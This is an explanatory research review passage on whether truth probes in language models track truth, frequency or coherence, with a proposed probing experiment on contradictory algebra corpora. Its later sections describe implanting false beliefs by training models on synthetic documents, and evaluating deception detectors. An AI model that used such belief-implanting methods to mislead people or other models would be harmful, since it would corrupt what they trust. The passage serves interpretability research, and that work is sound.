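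The best-known historical example is TruthfulQA, a 2021 set of questions for which this kind of agreement on a wrong answer exists. Joshi and colleagues describe early results in which larger models were generally less truthful on it, and a later finding that truthfulness rose again beyond a certain size. The early decline fits the idea that larger models learned popular falsehoods more thoroughly. But the test doesn't control how often each answer appeared in training or who gave it, so it can't show that the consistency of the errors caused the decline. Krestnikov treats the connection with TruthfulQA only as a hypothesis for future work.

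The comparison fits some misconceptions better than others. A model can memorise the belief that blood type affects personality as one repeated answer to one question, whereas the false rule a(b + c) = ab + c produces wrong answers to new problems. Homeopathy is more like the false rule, because its general principles give answers for new illnesses and remedies. Krestnikov proposes it as a subject for later experiments, along with abandoned scientific theories such as that of phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released.

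Real falsehoods also conflict with much other text, whereas the false algebra rules conflict with almost nothing in their corpus. Phlogiston theory needed special assumptions to explain why some materials gain weight when they burn. The theory that bad air spreads disease could not explain why outbreaks followed waterways. Krestnikov notes that scientific knowledge is full of connections, since one field uses another's theorems and experiments test engineers' calculations. At each connection, a false theory may need an exception that a true one doesn't.

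It is unclear how much these conflicts help a language model. In the algebra experiments, notes that recorded a false rule's failures made no difference, because the failures were regular and easy to predict. A conflict should affect the answer to a direct question only if the model uses the same knowledge to answer that question and to predict the text that contradicts the falsehood. A model could instead learn to predict chemistry textbooks and homeopathy websites separately, using the style of each page to tell which system to apply.

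Researchers could test this by training a model on text about an invented science. Half of the direct statements about one claim would be true and half would repeat a single falsehood, all in the same style. The researchers would then add documents that depend on the true claim without stating it, such as measurements or instructions that work only if it is true. If the model became more likely to give the true answer as more of these documents were added, the falsehood's conflicts with other text would be part of the reason. Errors in isolated algebra problems can't reveal this effect.

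Debunking also complicates matters, because an article that refutes a misconception usually states it first. A simple count of documents containing the false claim would therefore include many that reject it. Joshi and colleagues suggest that models might even use fact-checking sites to learn which statements belong together as true or false. In the algebra texts, by contrast, no document labels another's answer as a mistake.

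For these reasons, Krestnikov makes no claim about production models. Even in the later experiment that used educational web pages, the contradictions were in synthetic mathematics, not in the web pages. Production models also go through further training after they learn from a large corpus, and the Alpaca experiment suggests that a fairly small amount of it can change how often a model repeats misconceptions. A production model's TruthfulQA score is therefore weak evidence of which answers its original training favoured.

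## What truth representations inside models may be tracking

Most of the evidence so far comes from the answers a model favours. The linear probes in Joshi and colleagues' experiment instead read a model's internal activity. In many models, such probes can distinguish true statements from false ones, but they could be responding either to truth itself or to something that usually accompanies it, such as agreement with the surrounding text or with what most documents say.

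### What a truth probe measures

At each layer, a transformer produces a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are its activations. Researchers usually take the activations at a statement's last token because, as *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) explains, that position has gathered information from the whole statement. A linear probe turns them into a single score:

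score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A score above zero means "true". Researchers fit w and b to statements whose truth they already know, without changing the model. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, called a truth direction.

*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares several kinds of probe and finds that their accuracy peaks in a model's middle layers. Linear probes also did better there than a small neural network, so the information seems to be in a simple form.

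An accurate probe shows that the activations contain something that separates the true statements from the false ones, but not what it is. "The capital of France is Paris" is true, matches most documents on the subject, and is consistent with the other claims in them about France. "The capital of France is Rome" fails on all three counts. A probe trained on such sentences could use any of these differences.

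### How a truth direction can arise from prediction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how ordinary training could produce a truth direction. It starts from the hypothesis that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. This hypothesis resembles the persona account, but it doesn't require truthful and untruthful sources to write in different styles.

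Their evidence from real text is thin. In 2,913 news articles, annotators marked about 2.1 per cent of events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a merger fell through would contain a "false" event without making a false claim.

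The main experiment uses artificial sequences of four tokens, a subject and its attribute followed by a second subject and its attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the generator draws both at random from the full list. A model can therefore use the first attribute to predict whether the second will be correct.

A model can use this only if it has learned the right attribute for the first subject. Suppose there are 512 attributes and 1 per cent of sequences are false. A model that ignores the first fact gives a randomly chosen attribute a probability of about 1 in 51,200, for a loss of 15.6 bits when that attribute appears. A model that detects the false first fact gives each attribute a probability of 1 in 512, for a loss of 9 bits. Averaged over all sequences, using the first fact lowers the loss by about 0.08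 bits. The reduction approaches 1 bit when true and false sequences are equally common and the list of attributes is very long.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention layer on such sequences, 99 per cent of them true. Training had two phases:

- Within the first 1,000 batches, the model memorised the facts. It then predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty, even after a false first fact.
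- After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences, a linear probe could suddenly separate true sequences from false ones. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct second attribute after a false first fact.

The separation took longer to appear when false sequences were rarer, but it still appeared when only one in a thousand was false. It did not appear in the fully trained model when there were no false sequences.

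### The mechanism

A simplified version of the model shows how the separation works. When the model reaches the second subject, it combines information from the first two tokens. The subject "France" adds the memorised answer "Paris" and subtracts "France", while the attribute "Paris" adds "France" and subtracts "Paris".

| First fact | Contribution of the subject | Contribution of the attribute | Sum |
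|---|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | Paris − France | France − Paris | 0 |
| France, Rome | Paris − France | Italy − Rome | Paris − France + Italy − Rome |

A true fact's contributions to the vector cancel out, while a false fact leaves four pieces. The next operation, layer normalisation, divides the vector by its length. Suppose the rest of the vector has length 1 and each leftover piece has length 0.5, all at right angles. The total length is 1 after a true fact and √(1 + 4 × 0.25), or 1.41, after a false one, so normalisation shrinks the rest of the vector to 0.71 of its size in the false case. That part includes the prediction for the second subject, so the model becomes less confident. A probe can detect the same difference in size.

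In effect, the model compares the attribute it predicted with the one in the input. It can't do this until it has memorised the facts, which also explains the order of the two phases.

### Tests on larger models and ordinary sentences

Ravfogel and colleagues found the same two phases in small transformers trained on simple English sentences, such as statements about where people worked. But they trained each model on only one kind of fact, so the experiment doesn't show why one direction might work for many subjects.

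The researchers also tested Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model from Meta, on sentences about which languages people speak. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. When they shifted the model's activations in the direction from the average false statement to the average true one, the correct answer tended to become more likely, even after false sentences. This is stronger evidence than probe accuracy alone, because it shows that the direction affects what the model predicts.

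Finally, they examined Pythia-6.9B, an open model with saved copies from throughout its training. In each test, a factual statement followed others that were all true or all false, and they checked whether a probe could distinguish the two cases.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.76 |
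| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

In Pythia, both measures rise together, without the sharp second phase seen in the small model. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that new facts kept appearing in Pythia's training data, which would blur the phases. They found no sign that layer normalisation creates the separation in Pythia. The small-model result shows that training on prediction alone can produce a truth direction, but larger models may develop theirs in another way.

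### What this predicts for coherent falsehood

In the artificial sequences, the "true" attribute is the one that usually follows its subject. If the generator had paired France with Rome 99 per cent of the time, the model would have learned the same kind of direction, with Rome classed as true.

The false attributes were also random, so the experiment does not test coherent falsehoods, but the same arithmetic applies to them. Suppose half of the sequences follow the true list of facts and half follow one false list, in which France always goes with Rome. A model that has memorised both lists can use the first fact to identify the list, and then predict the second attribute exactly. A model that does not use the first fact has to split its probability between two answers, which adds 1 bit of loss. Training should therefore reward the model for tracking which list is in use, at least as strongly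 as it does with random errors.

A probe could then separate true sequences from false ones very well. But, as with Joshi and colleagues' agents, nothing would lead the model to treat the true list differently, and the direction would separate the two lists without marking either as correct.

If each fact instead came independently from one list or the other, the first fact would not help predict the second. Tracking the list would then save no bits, so the co-occurrence account gives no reason to expect a direction.

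A model that favours neither the true rule nor a coherent false one may still represent the difference between them clearly. Training on Krestnikov's coherent errors encourages this, because a model that identifies the false rule at the first false step can better predict the later ones.

### Unfamiliar facts and negated sentences

In one small model, a truth probe worked less well on facts the model was less likely to have learned, which suggests that it was not reading truth itself. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) studied Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B using pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and took the main direction in which the activations of each pair differed. This direction had an AUC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts, but 0.792 on 250 pairs from a collection with many obscure facts. The model could correctly complete only 32 per cent of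 a sample from that collection.

A direction fitted to affirmative sentences had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones. It therefore nearly always scored a false negated sentence, such as "The Sun is not a star", above a true one, such as "The Sun is not a planet". A direction that measures whether "Sun" and "star" belong together would behave this way, and Ravfogel and colleagues' mechanism makes that comparison.

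This doesn't mean the model ignores negation, because a direction fitted to both affirmative and negated sentences reached 0.954 on the negated ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that the affirmative and general directions become more alike as models become more capable, so the failure may mainly affect weaker models. Vicidomini is an independent researcher, and the negation result comes from a single small model.

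Probes for "correctness" may mainly detect familiar patterns. SONAR, a system from Meta, compresses a sentence into a list of numbers and reconstructs the sentence from it. Probes on those numbers separated working code from broken code with 96 per cent accuracy and grammatical sentences from scrambled ones with 93 per cent. They reached only 76 per cent on addition and failed on subtraction and multiplication. These figures come from a few days of exploratory work, and SONAR isn't trained as a chatbot, but they suggest that a probe can be very accurate when errors make text look odd and much weaker when only a calculation would reveal them.

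### Searching for truth by its consistency

A probe that learns from labels depends on people who know the answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Burns and colleagues, tried to avoid this with a method called contrast-consistent search. It pairs each statement with its negation and looks for a direction that gives the two opposite verdicts. If p⁺ is the probe's probability that the statement is true and p⁻ its probability that the negation is true, the search minimises

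[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) explains that the second term discourages the uninformative solution of setting both probabilities to 0.5. That solution scores 0.25, whereas probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.01.

Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 also score 0.01. The search therefore can't distinguish a direction for truth from its reverse, so another method is needed to determine which end means "true". Burns and colleagues proposed using conjunctions. "A and B" is true less often than either A or B alone, which can help identify the true end without labels.

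Many properties other than truth also pass the test, which is a bigger problem than reversal. Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a model would be as consistent as truth, but a committed homeopath also accepts either a claim or its negation, never both, so "what a homeopath would say" passes. So does an arbitrary rule that accepts a statement if it contains the word "river" and accepts its negation otherwise. The search can find such a property if the model's activations represent it in a simple enough form.

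*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) makes this objection in general terms and tests it. When the researchers added distracting features to the text, the search found those features instead of knowledge. The search's results also depended on the wording of the prompt, with no principled reason to choose one wording over another.

One reply is to remove distracting features before searching. The original method already subtracts the average difference between statements and their negations, so that the search doesn't just find the word "not". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) goes further by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately, which removes other prominent features. This can help when the distraction is something like a repeated phrase, but not when it is a coherent set of false answers, because nothing in the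 search identifies that set as the one to remove.

### Training false facts into a model

Researchers can separate truth from the content of a model's training data by training the model on documents that all present the same false claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.3 70B in *Believe It or Not*. For each of 24 false claims, they used another model to generate 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true. They then trained Llama on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

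They then applied a probe trained on general knowledge. A false fact counted as implanted if the probe labelled the false answer true and the real answer false. This happened for most of the facts, but not for the most absurd ones, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The probe therefore doesn't track truth itself, since documents alone could reverse its labels.

A convincing prompt had much the same effect on the probe, without any training. But the prompted model often stopped asserting the false fact when the researchers told it to scrutinise its answers or had another model argue against it, while the trained models usually kept asserting theirs. A high probe score can therefore reflect the text in the model's context, as the effect of false sentences on Llama 3 8B also suggests.

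Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test, looking for any direction that could expose the implanted facts. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They then trained probes on all but one of these 60 subjects and tested them on the one left out.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Could the stricter probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
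| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event before the data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Usually |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Usually |

A probe can detect an implanted fact even if the model doesn't "disbelieve" it. One of these probes relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seemed. The invented documents also used more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, which could have made them detectable. The 20 true facts, implanted in the same way, were meant to control for such clues but may not have done so fully.

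Plausibility also mattered in the behavioural tests. On most measures, the probability that the original model gave to a false answer explained about 60 per cent of the variation in how well training implanted it. This fits both alternatives to truth. A false law of gravity, for example, contradicts many direct statements in the original training text and also conflicts with its accounts of orbits and tides. Slocum and colleagues didn't vary these two kinds of conflict separately.

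Making the documents more consistent with the false story, and so with one another, made the model repeat the false claim more often, as did stating the story more directly. Making them more realistic had much less effect, and replacing credible institutions with fictional ones had almost none. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found a preference for newspapers, perhaps because their documents, unlike these, contradicted one another.

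Even a notice at the top of each document labeling its contents false reduced the model's acceptance of only the most absurd claims. Training on conversations with instructions to pretend the claims were true kept the model from accepting them. These comparisons measured the model's answers, not its activations, but they suggest that it learned the claims the documents repeated even when a notice labeled them false.

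### Playing a part and accepting a claim

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied pretence by having Llama 3.3 70B speak as historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted some claims now known to be false. They compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. The probe scale runs from 0 for an average false statement to 1 for an average true one.

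| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in further reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper training on the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't a like-for-like comparison because it uses different false claims. Its probe score comes mainly from claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities. Still, a model can defend a claim in most conversations while its probe score moves only slightly. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that misalignment training rotated the truth direction considerably, so they had to fit a new probe to each retrained model. They acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or how likely a statement is to appear in text.

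Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for signs of doubt instead of using truth labels. They estimated which words a middle layer's activations point towards, then counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". In Qwen3-8B, an implanted false fact produced few such words, but other false facts still produced many, so the implanted fact had not damaged the model's general ability to register falsehood.

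They also trained one model on thousands of different false facts, each stated in a special part of the prompt before a document that assumed it was true. When they put a new false fact there, the model's activations showed almost no sign of doubt. Yet the model gave up such facts under pressure more readily than models trained on a single false fact. Activations that show little doubt therefore don't guarantee a stable answer.

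Implanting a fact through training also doesn't give researchers a known "belief" to check a probe against. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that testing whether the training worked requires the same methods as finding out what a model without that training believes. The model may also be role-playing, or may accept the fact only in some contexts.

### A probing experiment on contradictory algebra

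Nobody knows exactly how often each claim appeared in a pretrained model's training data, or what contradicted it. Both are known for Krestnikov's corpora, but Krestnikov measured only the behaviour of models trained on them, "leaving activation-level analysis for future work". Applying that analysis to these models would be fairly simple.

The corpus could contain factoring problems that are all solved correctly, and equations that are solved correctly in 20 per cent of cases and by one false rule in the other 80 per cent. Researchers would train a probe to separate correct factoring solutions from new random errors, then apply it to the equations without retraining it. A probe that tracked truth, regularity or frequency would pick out the same factoring solutions, but its results on the equations would depend on which of the three it tracked.

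| Solution to an equation | Probe tracks truth | Probe tracks fit with a learned rule | Probe tracks the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | True | False |
| Follows the corpus's false rule | False | True | True |
| New random error | False | False | False |

A probe trained directly on correct and false-rule equations might separate them well, but that would show only that the model distinguishes the two rules. The probe must also transfer from factoring to equations in a model trained entirely on correct solutions. If it doesn't, results from the contradictory corpus will be inconclusive.

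The probe should read the activations at the line break after the answer, so that the last token is always the same. Vicidomini found that without a full stop after the answer, a probe could do slightly better than chance before the first layer had computed anything, because it was reading the answer word itself.

A second pair of corpora would test the co-occurrence account. Both would have several problems in each document, and equal numbers of solutions that follow the true rule and a false one. In the first corpus, all the solutions in a document would follow the same rule, while in the second, the rule would be chosen at random for each problem. If co-occurrence between problems creates the direction, a probe should separate the rules better in a model trained on the first corpus. Problems whose false rule affects only one step would work best, because with several false steps, tracking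 the rule would help the model predict later steps even within a single solution.

The researchers could then shift the activations along the direction, as Ravfogel and colleagues did, and measure the family share before and after. If the share of correct answers rose, the model would be using the direction to choose between the rules. If it stayed the same, the probe would have found information the model doesn't use for that choice, at least not in that form.
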